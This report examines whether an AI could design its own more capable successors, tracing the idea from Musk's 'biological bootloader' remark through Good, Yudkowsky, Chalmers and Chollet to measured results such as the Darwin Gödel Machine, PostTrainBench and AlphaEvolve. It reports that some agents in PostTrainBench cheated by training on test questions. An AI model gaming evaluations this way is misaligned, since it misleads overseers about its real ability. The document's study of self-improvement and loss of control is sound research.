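# Bootloader scenarios: whether a first AI could design its own successors, and how fast

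## Musk's image and the argument behind it

In a bootloader scenario, people build a first AI, and that AI, rather than people, designs its more capable successors. The name comes from a tweet Elon Musk posted on 3 August 2014: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." Musk added that this was, unfortunately, "increasingly probable". Digital superintelligence here means software that outdoes every human at every kind of mental work.

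*Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced this post and another from the same day, in which Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bostrom worried that machines might improve their own abilities faster than human programmers could, and that people would then depend on the machines' choices much as gorillas now depend on people's. Musk also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*.

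A shorter version also circulates, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk* as "We are the biological bootloader for AI, effectively". Musk said this on episode 1169 of the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience*, which streamed live on 7 September 2018. In The Singju Post's transcript, he introduces it as a comment made some years earlier and begins with "it feels like". He went on to say that people were building "progressively greater intelligence" and would end up as a very small share of all the intelligence there is. When Rogan suggested that AI would be able to improve itself, Musk agreed. He thought the result might be terrible or great, but that people would not control it.

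Musk explained the image more fully in a conversation with Jack Ma of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 29 August 2019 (He and He, 2019, *Jack Ma and Elon Musk talk AI in Shanghai*). Musk told the audience that a boot loader is "the minimal bit of code necessary for a computer to start". He also predicted that writing AI would probably be the last job left to people, and that "eventually, the AI will just write its own software" (ITPro, *Ma and Musk trade clashing view in AI threat*).

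On 2 April 2025 Musk restated his 2014 post without the word "hope": "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". The essayist Ginevra Davis, in Arena's *The Silicon Man*, reads the new post as Musk's surrender, mixed with some awe, after ten years of trying to fit superintelligence into a human future. *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, in the newsletter oligarchwatch, describes it as very nearly a claim that humanity exists to produce its own replacement. Both readings go beyond the post, in which Musk makes a forecast without saying whether the outcome is good.

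Musk's later verdicts do not fit together easily. In October 2026 he allowed that humanity might count as a success if it served as bootloader for a superintelligence that then spread beyond Earth. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) adds that he still warned about safety. An interviewer for Tablet magazine raised the image again in a podcast of 1 December 2026. In the Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, yet wants people to stay on as a last safeguard. His reason is that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas humans have shown they can cope with conditions on Earth.

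Musk's forecast has hardly changed in twelve years, and he has offered little argument for it. The remark about AI writing its own software comes closest to describing a mechanism.

### What a bootloader does

When someone switches on a computer, its working memory is empty. The operating system, the program that manages all the others, is on a disk, and the computer needs a program to read the disk. Manufacturers solve this by putting a small program on a chip that keeps its contents without power. The processor runs that program first. It checks the hardware and finds the bootloader, which copies the core of the operating system into memory. The processor then jumps to the core's first instruction, and the operating system takes control of the machine. The bootloader stays on the disk and does nothing more until the next restart.

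In the AI scenario, too, something small starts something much larger and then loses control of it. A computer also starts up in stages, with each program loading a bigger one, which resembles a chain of AI systems that each produce the next.

The comparison leaves out the hardest part of the job, which is designing the more capable system. A bootloader loads an operating system that engineers have already written and tested, and it loads the same one every time. An AI that is to produce a more capable AI has no finished system to load, so it has to work out what the better system would be.

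Checking a new AI is also harder than the bootloader metaphor suggests. On many computers, the bootloader verifies the operating system before running it by checking the file's digital signature against a key the manufacturer stored in advance. This works because somebody has already approved that exact file. No approved copy of a new AI exists, so anyone who wants to know whether it is better than the old one has to find out another way.

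The human contribution to AI is also more than "minimal". Davis points out that developers train today's leading models on trillions of words and word fragments of human writing, and people also supply the chips, electricity and buildings. Musk's wish to keep humanity as a safeguard does have a fair parallel in computing, since a bootloader can often start a rescue system if the operating system is damaged. But somebody has to be able to restart the machine, and the 2014 post was about losing that kind of power.

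### Humanity as bootloader, or the first AI

In Musk's sentence, humanity is the bootloader. This is a claim about what happens to people, who start something that then passes out of their control. It could come true even if no AI ever designed another. Human engineers might keep designing every model, each more capable than the last, until the models ran most of the world's affairs. Musk's description to Rogan is close to this, since it has people doing the building.

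The first AI can also be the bootloader. People build one system of modest ability, and that system designs the next. This is a claim about who does the design work, and it could come true while people stayed in charge. A company might let an AI design each new model and still decide whether to train, sell or switch off the model.

The bootloader scenario, as defined at the start, concerns who does the design work, which is a separate question from who is in control. If AI writes most of a company's code, that bears on the first question but leaves the second open. Losing control of an AI that human engineers designed would bear out Musk's fear without showing that AI can design its own successors.

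### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's seed AI

The argument for such a scenario is about half a century older than Musk's post. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German ciphers in wartime, published it in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The title of Barrat's book echoes that line.

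The argument that one machine could build a better one is fairly strong. Suppose the best machine that human engineers can build is a better designer than they are. Given the same time, money and equipment, it should be able to build something better than itself, unless it is already the best that anyone could build. But if building it took thousands of engineers, several years and a warehouse full of chips, the machine would need comparable resources, or enough extra skill to manage with less.

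The step from a better machine to an explosion is much weaker. Good's reasoning doesn't establish how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to arrive. Each improvement could be smaller than the last and take longer, and Good's premises would still hold.

Good's argument also started from a strong assumption, that a machine could already beat everyone at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started from a weaker one. Around 2000 he introduced the term "seed AI", which he described at length in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001). A seed AI is an AI built to understand itself and repeatedly modify itself, each time from a better starting point. It may begin far below human level in most respects, but it must be good enough at designing AI to make the next version a little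 better at designing AI. Yudkowsky calls this process recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion occurs if the process speeds up and carries AI far beyond human ability.

The lower starting requirement makes the first step easier to believe but the later steps harder. Good defined his machine as one that surpasses everyone at everything, so it would surpass everyone at design too. A seed AI that is mediocre at most things is not guaranteed to be good at design. It might fail to find any improvement, or find one and not recognise it.

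### How people train a model

The way people make AI has changed since Yudkowsky wrote, and so has what "designing a better AI" involves. Yudkowsky pictured a program that could read its own code and rewrite it part by part. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a page of text, into an output, such as the next word. The calculation contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine what the model does. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and so far people can only partly interpret them.

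Training sets the weights. Engineers begin with random weights and feed the network text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network predicts each token from the ones before it. A training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, calculates which way each weight should move to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly that way. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Afterwards engineers usually train the model further on tasks. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, a checker scores the attempt, and the training program shifts the weights to make successful kinds of attempts more likely. Training a large model keeps many thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. People in the field call the computing power used to train models, run them and try out ideas "compute". They compare new models with earlier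 ones using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

Someone who designs a new model designs a training recipe, which covers the structure of the network, the choice of text and tasks, the rule for adjusting the weights, and the amount of compute to spend on each stage. Because a full training run is expensive, researchers first test ideas on small models and keep those that seem likely to work at full size. An AI doing this work would likewise have to propose a change, write the code, run the trial, interpret the result and decide what to try next. It could also leave the weights as they are and improve the scaffold, the ordinary program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Either a modified copy of the designer or a newly trained model would count as the successor.

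### The argument as six premises

A seed system here is the first AI that can design a better AI. A round is one pass from an idea for a better system to a working successor that takes over the research. In these terms, Good and Yudkowsky's argument has six premises.

1. People can build a seed system.
2. The seed system can supply the ideas for a successor. Carrying out experiments that human researchers have thought up would not be enough.
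3. It can tell that the successor is better, with the help of a proof, a test or some other evaluator that does not depend on human judgement at every turn.
4. It would build the successor, either because its own goals favour doing so or because people set it to the task.
5. The gains do not shrink too fast from one round to the next.
6. The rounds do not take too long.

If all six hold, AI's own design work takes it far beyond human ability soon enough to matter to people alive today.

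Together, the first four premises imply one round, in which the seed system designs a successor. For a second round, the successor must be able to do what the seed system did, on a problem that may be harder because the easy improvements have already been made. The premises about ideas, evaluation and willingness therefore have to hold again at each round, and the process can stop at any round where one of them fails.

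The last two premises separate a bootloader scenario from an intelligence explosion, and simple arithmetic shows how much the outcome depends on them. Suppose the first round makes an AI 10 per cent better at research. If each later round brings half the percentage gain of the one before, the AI never becomes more than about 21 per cent better than it was at the start. If every round brings the full 10 per cent, fifty rounds make it more than a hundred times better. Those rounds take half a century if each lasts a year, and less than a year if each lasts a week. AI designs its own successors in all of these cases, but only steady gains with short rounds resemble what Good described.

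The premise about willingness covers two cases, because either the seed system or people could decide to build a successor. A seed system with goals of its own might refuse to build a successor that might not share them, which would stop the chain even if the system were able to continue it. If people give the instruction, the premise depends on whether anyone would hold back. Musk told Rogan that years of trying to persuade people to slow AI down had been futile. That is one man's experience from before 2018, and it is better evidence of how hard people are to persuade than of what a company or government would do with a working seed system.

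The argument needs all six premises to be true, so moderate confidence in each gives lower confidence in the conclusion. A reader who gives each premise a probability of 80 per cent, and treats them as independent, should put the conclusion at about 26 per cent. But the premises are not independent. An AI that is very good at finding ideas for a successor is probably also good at judging experiments, and one that can do both may find ways to shorten a round. If some of the premises are true, the others are more likely to be true as well, so multiplying the probabilities probably gives too low a figure.

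A premise can also be only partly true. If an AI can run experiments but cannot choose them well, people can choose them, and progress may still be much faster than when people did everything. That would not strictly be a bootloader scenario, since people would still share in the design. It could gradually become one as people handed over more tasks, in which case there might be no clear date when the first seed system appeared.

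## How capable the first system must be

The argument's first premise, that people can build a seed system, is hard to judge without knowing what such a system must be able to do. Good required a machine that outdoes everyone at everything, while Yudkowsky required only one that can improve the design of AI a little. Other writers have put the threshold in between, or defined it by something other than general intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks it is a mistake to look for a threshold, because he believes no single mind can design a better mind.

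### Chalmers's three steps

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's argument into explicit premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades. He made all three predictions on the condition that no disaster, ban or unwillingness keeps people or machines from using their abilities.

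Chalmers based the step to AI partly on evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers have foresight, so he argued that they should be able to do it much faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, because improving how people conceive does not make their children more intelligent. Simulating a human brain may not be either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation would not be more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. They have done both with today's models,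 so this assumption has held up well. But it does not require a seed system, since human engineers could extend the method all the way to AI+ themselves.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is the first in which an AI has to do the design work. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some margin, so it should be able to create something at least that much more intelligent than anything AI₀ could create. The same reasoning applies to AI₂, AI₃ and so on up to AI++. The argument works only if more intelligence always brings proportionally more ability to design intelligence, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. He thought this was the most promising place to attack the argument. There might be an upper limit to intelligence, the gains might shrink from one generation to the next, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

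Chalmers also gave a version that does not require general intelligence. In it, G is any capacity that can vary in degree, such as programming skill. G(x) is how much of it system x has, and G′(x) is the most that any system x can create would have. The loop can start with x if G′(x) is greater than G(x). If δ is the ratio of G′(x) to G(x), the loop continues if a system with δ times as much G as its creator can also create systems with at least δ times as much G as its creator could. After n generations, G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. If δ is 2, seven generations are enough for a hundredfold gain.

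This condition does not require a human-level system. Chalmers noted that the loop could in principle start with a system far below that level, as Yudkowsky supposed, but he found it unclear whether any such system could design a better one. He also had thin evidence that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence among humans. He compared Alan Turing, whose designs led to the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. But Turing drew on decades of work in logic, and teams of engineers built the machines.

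### An AI that could work in an AI laboratory

An average human cannot design an AI, so a system that only just reached Chalmers's lowest level would probably not start the loop. The AI researchers Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set a higher requirement in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). An AI could be able to run a household and still be of no use in an AI laboratory, in which case progress would still depend on how fast and how deeply people can think. They argue that the explosion starts only when a sufficiently qualified AI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

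Loosemore and Goertzel also thought the AI absolutely must be able to understand its own design. They thought this followed from the definition of AGI, since some humans would understand the design and an AGI can do whatever humans can. In a reply included in the 2012 book version of their *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the futurist Peter Bishop questioned this. He pointed out that people do not understand how their own minds work and might build an AGI without ever finding out. If the AGI were a neural network, perhaps nobody, including the AGI itself, could explain its judgements.

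Bishop's description fits modern models, but engineers improve training recipes without being able to interpret the weights, and an AI could do the same. It would need to be good at AI research. Understanding its own workings would help but would not be essential.

The idea of an AI qualified for laboratory work remains rather loose. Laboratories employ some people to choose experiments, others to write code and others to keep thousands of chips running, and an AI might qualify for one of these jobs years before another. Chollet based his argument on the fact that a single good researcher doesn't build a frontier model alone.

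### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, published his essay on 27 November 2017. Early readers cited it as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but his own list of essays has "Implausibility". He argued that intelligence depends on a body, upbringing and culture as well as a brain, and develops in response to particular problems. A newborn human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and a gifted person born ten thousand years ago would have had no writing and little to learn from. In his view, improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, just as a faster conveyor belt does not speed up the rest of a factory. Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptional power or solve the great outstanding problems.

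Chollet's argument about design bears most directly on a seed system. He thought that no individual could build a superhuman AI, but that civilisation may manage it through the work of countless people over a very long time, with the help of books, mathematics, computers and the internet. He expected that the resulting AIs, like individual people, could contribute to the next advance but could not develop a greater AI themselves, "no more than any of us can". In AI Podcast's *François Chollet* he accepts that systems can improve themselves, but says that each improvement turns some other part of the system into the bottleneck. This claim is about the size of later gains, and it could be true even if an AI can design its successor.

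Yudkowsky answered point by point nine days later, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that every mind needs experience of its surroundings, but saw no reason to think it must need a lot. He wrote that an AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, he wrote, and this did not prevent humans from becoming far more capable than them. He thought gifted people were poor evidence about machines, because all human brains share essentially one design, and none has ever been a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than normal.

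His main evidence on civilisation came from the board game Go. Players had built up knowledge of the game over many generations, and no one person could have reinvented it all and beaten the masters. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days, playing only against itself. This shows that a machine can overtake an accumulated human skill without drawing on it. But Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days. A proposed AI design has to go through training runs before anyone knows whether it is good. Human engineers also built AlphaGo Zero, and it could not design a better program.

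AI has since gone well beyond games. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, lists two examples among AI's recent results. One is a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves under an outside force, can break down in finite time. The other is the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Computers can check much of this work, as they can with games, so it still differs from open-ended research. But it is now hard to argue that greater problem-solving ability leaves the major problems unsolved.

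Yudkowsky also argued that human minds combine inefficiently, so a machine could outperform a large group without matching its total brainpower. He cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Chess is a poor model for research in this respect, because the crowd had to agree on one move at a time, while researchers can split up a problem and try many ideas at once.

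Yudkowsky's thought experiment about AI researchers is more persuasive. He imagined that their brains ran a thousand times faster but their computers did not. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of only fifty, because the researchers would have to wait for experiments and make do with smaller ones. That number could be wrong, but it is hard to believe that progress would not speed up at all. If it would, then Chollet was wrong to say that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

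### Copies of an AI as a research community

A seed system need not work alone, because people can copy a trained AI, unlike a trained human expert, as often as they have chips to run it. Chollet is right that nobody has designed a frontier AI alone, but he compared one person with one AI, not with many copies of it. Loosemore and Goertzel considered copying one of the most important mechanisms of an intelligence explosion, because the copies would form an "instant community of collaborating experts". The explosion would start more slowly if each copy needed a supercomputer, since people might then be able to run hundreds of copies within a couple of years but not a million.

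Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They estimate that effective compute, the amount of hardware multiplied by gains in software efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would provide enough to run ten billion copies of an AI for every copy running today, which is more copies than there are people. They do not assume that the trend will last. They expect cheaper hardware and better algorithms to cut the cost of a fixed AI workload about fourfold a year even if investment does not rise, so a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years.

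Many copies of one model would not necessarily make a good research community. They share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, whereas a thousand people make different mistakes and can correct one another. The copies would also compete for chips to run their experiments. Still, they answer much of Chollet's objection. If it takes a civilisation to design an AI, the copies could do much of the work, and their training data would give them much of what that civilisation has written down.

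### The introspection threshold

A different kind of threshold comes from the theory of computation. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) asked what a program must contain to keep rewriting itself without outside help. They began with John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s wondered why machines that build other machines usually produce something simpler than themselves, while living things do not. He proposed that above a critical size, a machine can build others at least as complex as itself. His design for a self-copying machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape that describes all three. The copier duplicates the tape, the constructor follows one copy to build a new machine, and the controller attaches the other copy to it.

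Zhang and colleagues had a program simulate itself instead of building itself. They used Kleene's recursion theorem, which concerns any computable rule f that turns every program into some program. The theorem guarantees that at least one program e behaves as f(e) does. If f turns a program into one that simulates it for at most T steps, then e simulates itself for at most T steps. Introspection here means only this self-simulation. They then added an evaluator, which scores the simulated run, and a modifier, which writes a changed program as the successor. The successor can also read, simulate, score and modify its own code. Much like von Neumann's machine and tape, the combined program consists of a working body and a description from which it can reconstruct that body.

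The paper proves that such a program can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps, and that it keeps the ability to modify itself until the last step. It also proves a kind of converse. If a finite system can write any change into any part of its own code, receives none of its code from outside, and works out every change itself, then it must contain a complete description of itself.

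The ability to become any program does not by itself lead a system to improve. In the proof, the evaluator accepts every change, and the modifier goes through all possible texts in order until it reaches the target. This process can reach every worse successor as well as a better one, and another theorem in the paper shows that no general procedure can always tell them apart.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that below some critical level of self-modelling, AI systems that modify themselves accumulate errors or stop improving, while at or above it each round of changes brings a real gain. Their theorems do not establish this, and they add that a program with the right structure might still fail to improve. They credit current models with only "quasi-introspection", and they base this assessment on how the models work, not on the mathematics. Models have some knowledge of what they can and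 cannot do, but they predict their own behaviour poorly and do not reliably find their own errors. Zhang and colleagues also found no evidence that deployed models can read and change their own weights.

The assumption that the system receives none of its code from outside matters a great deal for a bootloader scenario, and it is false in an AI company. The weights, training programs and scaffold are all files, which an AI with the right permissions could copy or edit with ordinary tools. Zhang and colleagues recognise this route but regard it as dependence on outside support, which this report's definition of a seed system allows. A seed system could also train a new model and leave itself unchanged. It would then not need a complete description of itself, just as human engineers can train models without a complete description of their own brains.

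### Which thresholds can be tested

Loosemore and Goertzel's threshold is the easiest to test, because researchers can give an AI a laboratory employee's work and compare the results. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, cites three such benchmarks, MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench. They contain long tasks in machine-learning engineering, experimentation and the replication of published papers. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, thinks current models are already capable enough to make recursive self-improvement seem plausible.

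Chalmers's starting condition can also be tested, though at greater expense. Researchers would have an AI design a successor, then compare how well the two design AI. One success would show that the loop can start, but testing proportionality would take several generations. Chollet's claim is harder to test because nobody can remove civilisation from the experiment. A company could test whether copies of an AI can produce a better model without its human researchers, but the copies would still be using human books, chips and electricity. There is no agreed scale for self-modelling yet, which makes the introspection conjecture hard to test, but a self-contained AI that kept improving for many rounds without a full description of itself would count strongly against it.

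Burtsev argues that the threshold for a self-amplifying loop depends on the whole research system, including its people, computers and procedures, and need not lie at any particular level of AI ability. He defines R = χa/σ, where a is how strongly a gain in the AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that effect that survives review, testing and training to reach the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify from round to round if R is above 1 and fade if it is below. For example, if a is 2, σ is 1 and 40 per cent of the effect gets through, R is 0.8. If the laboratory improves its review process so that 60 per cent gets through, R rises to 1.2 with the same AI.

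Crossing this threshold might not be visible at first, because amplification can begin slowly, and extra money or compute can also produce rapid progress while R stays below 1. Existing benchmarks cannot show whether it has been crossed, because they score an AI's research work without tracing its effect on the development of the next model. Burtsev notes that tracing this effect would require measurements over successive development cycles.

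## What an AI changes when it builds a better one

Burtsev's ratio depends on how much of an AI's work ends up in the next system. An AI can contribute at almost any stage of building a model, but it now does far more at some stages than others.

### One round, step by step

Each round of building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, starts with an idea and moves through small experiments, a full training run, further training, and testing. It ends with the new model being used in research. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a detailed account of AI's part in this work at the company up to May 2026.

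People still supply most of the ideas. An Anthropic employee says that humans come up with ideas and the models then implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. There are exceptions, such as an April 2026 safety project in which Claude agents designed every experiment, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

AI is strongest at small experiments. According to Anthropic, Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person. It also helps keep large training jobs running. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of them, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag behind the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

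Agents can now gather the examples for further training, write the training program and run it, at least on small models. AI also does some of the checking. A Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code. In a test on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But finding bugs in code is a different job from judging whether a new model is better. Once the new model is in use, it starts work on its own successor. Claude already writes most of the code added to Anthropic's codebase.

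Schlak (2026) reported in Der Spiegel that, as of mid-2026, no AI could make a complete, improved copy of itself, though AI could improve small parts of its own software. People still decided which part of the code the AI should improve, according to Zitong Yang, who had recently defended a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI.

### The layers an AI can redesign

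Some parts are much easier to change than others. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, describe an agent as a model inside a scaffold, working in an environment that supplies its tasks. They write a step of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Φₖ)

Here Xₖ is the part that changes at version k, Φₖ is the feedback on how well the system is doing, and Iₖ is the "improver", meaning whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies the changes. X can be the scaffold, the weights, the environment or the improver itself. An agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving agents, and Liu and colleagues count improvement as recursive only when it changes the improver.

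The scaffold is the shallowest layer, since a change to it takes effect the next time the agent runs.

An AI can choose or write a model's training data, the text and tasks it learns from, without changing the program that does the training. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter throws out the bad attempts, and the model trains on the rest. A later system, Absolute Zero, also has the model invent the problems, and runs code to check them. Genewein and colleagues think it is plausible that models that reason at length before answering already help produce better training data for the next generation.

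An AI can also train a model's weights further, choosing the data, method and settings. The training code is a layer below that, and determines how the weights change and how efficiently training uses the chips. The architecture, the structure of the network, is the deepest layer of software. Testing a change to it usually means training a model from scratch.

### The scaffold: the Darwin Gödel Machine

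More than twenty years ago, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would help. Nobody can construct such proofs for a realistic AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its program starts with one coding agent, a scaffold around a language model, and builds an archive of that agent's descendants. On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, each pass works as follows.

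1. The program picks a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection and existing children lower it, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on 10 tasks. If the child can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the most successful agents attempt 200 in all.
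5. The program archives every child that runs and can still edit code, including those that score below their parents. It discards the others.

After 80 passes, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 per cent for the first. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The first agent could only run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Its descendants could view selected lines, replace short passages, make several attempts at a task, and have another model choose the best. These are sensible refinements, and the first agent was deliberately simple, so part of the gain was easy to achieve.

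In one control experiment, the original agent made all the modifications, however good its descendants had become. Scores rose at first and then levelled off. This is fairly direct evidence of recursion, since the improved agents were better than the original at making further improvements. In a second control, the program kept only the latest version, so one bad change could spoil the passes that followed. With the archive, the program could recover from bad changes, and the ancestors of the best agent include two that scored worse than their own parents.

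The new scaffold also worked with models that were not used in the search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0 per cent of a SWE-bench sample with the original scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one. With the original scaffold, the earlier Claude model used in the search had scored about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the stronger model brought almost no improvement until it had a better scaffold.

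But the loop never changed the language model's weights or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and incurred substantial fees for model use, and its best agent still performed worse than the leading commercial ones. According to Anthropic, models have since saturated SWE-bench, so ordinary development raised scores well beyond what 80 rounds of scaffold changes achieved.

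Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a whole branch of the family tree is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. SIA changes the scaffold and the weights together. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), SIA's developers report that this works better than changing the scaffold alone.

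### Further training: agents that train other models

Changing a model's weights is harder to automate, because a mistake can waste hours of computing. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do it. Each agent received a small base model, trained only to predict text, and one benchmark on which to improve it. The agent had ten hours, one high-end chip and internet access, but was given no training data or starter code. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, which ranged from school arithmetic to medical advice.

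In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach the base model Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The model solved none of the problems in an initial check. Claude found a dataset online, wrote a training program and added a filter to remove problems that resembled the test. Its first attempt used about 203,000 examples and ran out of time after nearly six hours. Claude cut the set to 20,000, trained again and fixed an error caused by a missing file, and the model scored 28.7 per cent. With 48 minutes left, Claude trained on 30,000 examples and raised the score to 37.3 per cent. Using Claude cost $4.62, not counting the chip.

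Engineers would recognise this work, including the misjudged first run. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score across all the tasks from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent. The developers' own further training of the same models raises it to 51.1 per cent. Part of the agents' gain was fairly basic, since base models often fail because they do not answer in the required format, and a few worked examples in the prompt raise their score to 18.1 per cent without any training.

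Agents did beat the developers on some narrow targets. One trained Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 67 for Google's official version. But Google had to train its version for general use, while the agent only had to improve the score on one test. Some agents also cheated, for example by training on the test questions, so Rank and colleagues used another model to look for cheating and gave any agent it caught the untrained model's score.

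Scores rose quickly after March. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a study published in November, tested newer models and a scaffold designed for this work.

| Who did the further training | Average score (per cent) | Reported by |
|---|---:|---|
| Nobody | 7.5 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | Rank and colleagues |
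| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | *TrainExplorer* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | *TrainExplorer* |
| GLM-5.2 with the TrainExplorer scaffold | 39.0 | *TrainExplorer* |
| The models' developers | 51.1 | Rank and colleagues |

GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, scored 31.7 in an ordinary coding scaffold, so the special scaffold added more than seven points. The special scaffold was meant to correct two habits. Agents tended to choose a training method at the start and only adjust its details, and they changed several things at once, which made it hard to tell what had helped. The special scaffold offers the agent methods from more than 300 research papers and allows only one change per experiment. GLM-5.2 switched strategy 37.5 per cent of the time with it, compared with 9.5 per cent in the ordinary scaffold.

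PostTrainBench shows that agents can now carry out this stage of a round from start to finish, and that within a year they closed most of the gap to the developers' results on this measure. It doesn't show an agent making its successor, because the models the agents trained have at most about four billion weights and are far weaker than the agents.

### The training code

Changes to training code can directly benefit the next model, and Google has used one such change in production. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests run and score the results, and a database selects promising programs to include in the next prompts. One target was a kernel (a small routine that the chips run repeatedly) used in training Gemini itself. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller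 ones, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

So Gemini helped to speed up its own training, but only slightly. The two figures imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time, which limited the possible saving. If each generation saved another 1 per cent in this way, halving the training time would take about seventy generations. The labour saved may matter more, since AlphaEvolve optimised a kernel with days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

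A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure, regularly used for chip design and other work. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. A company that has spent less effort than Google on its training code presumably has more left to gain.

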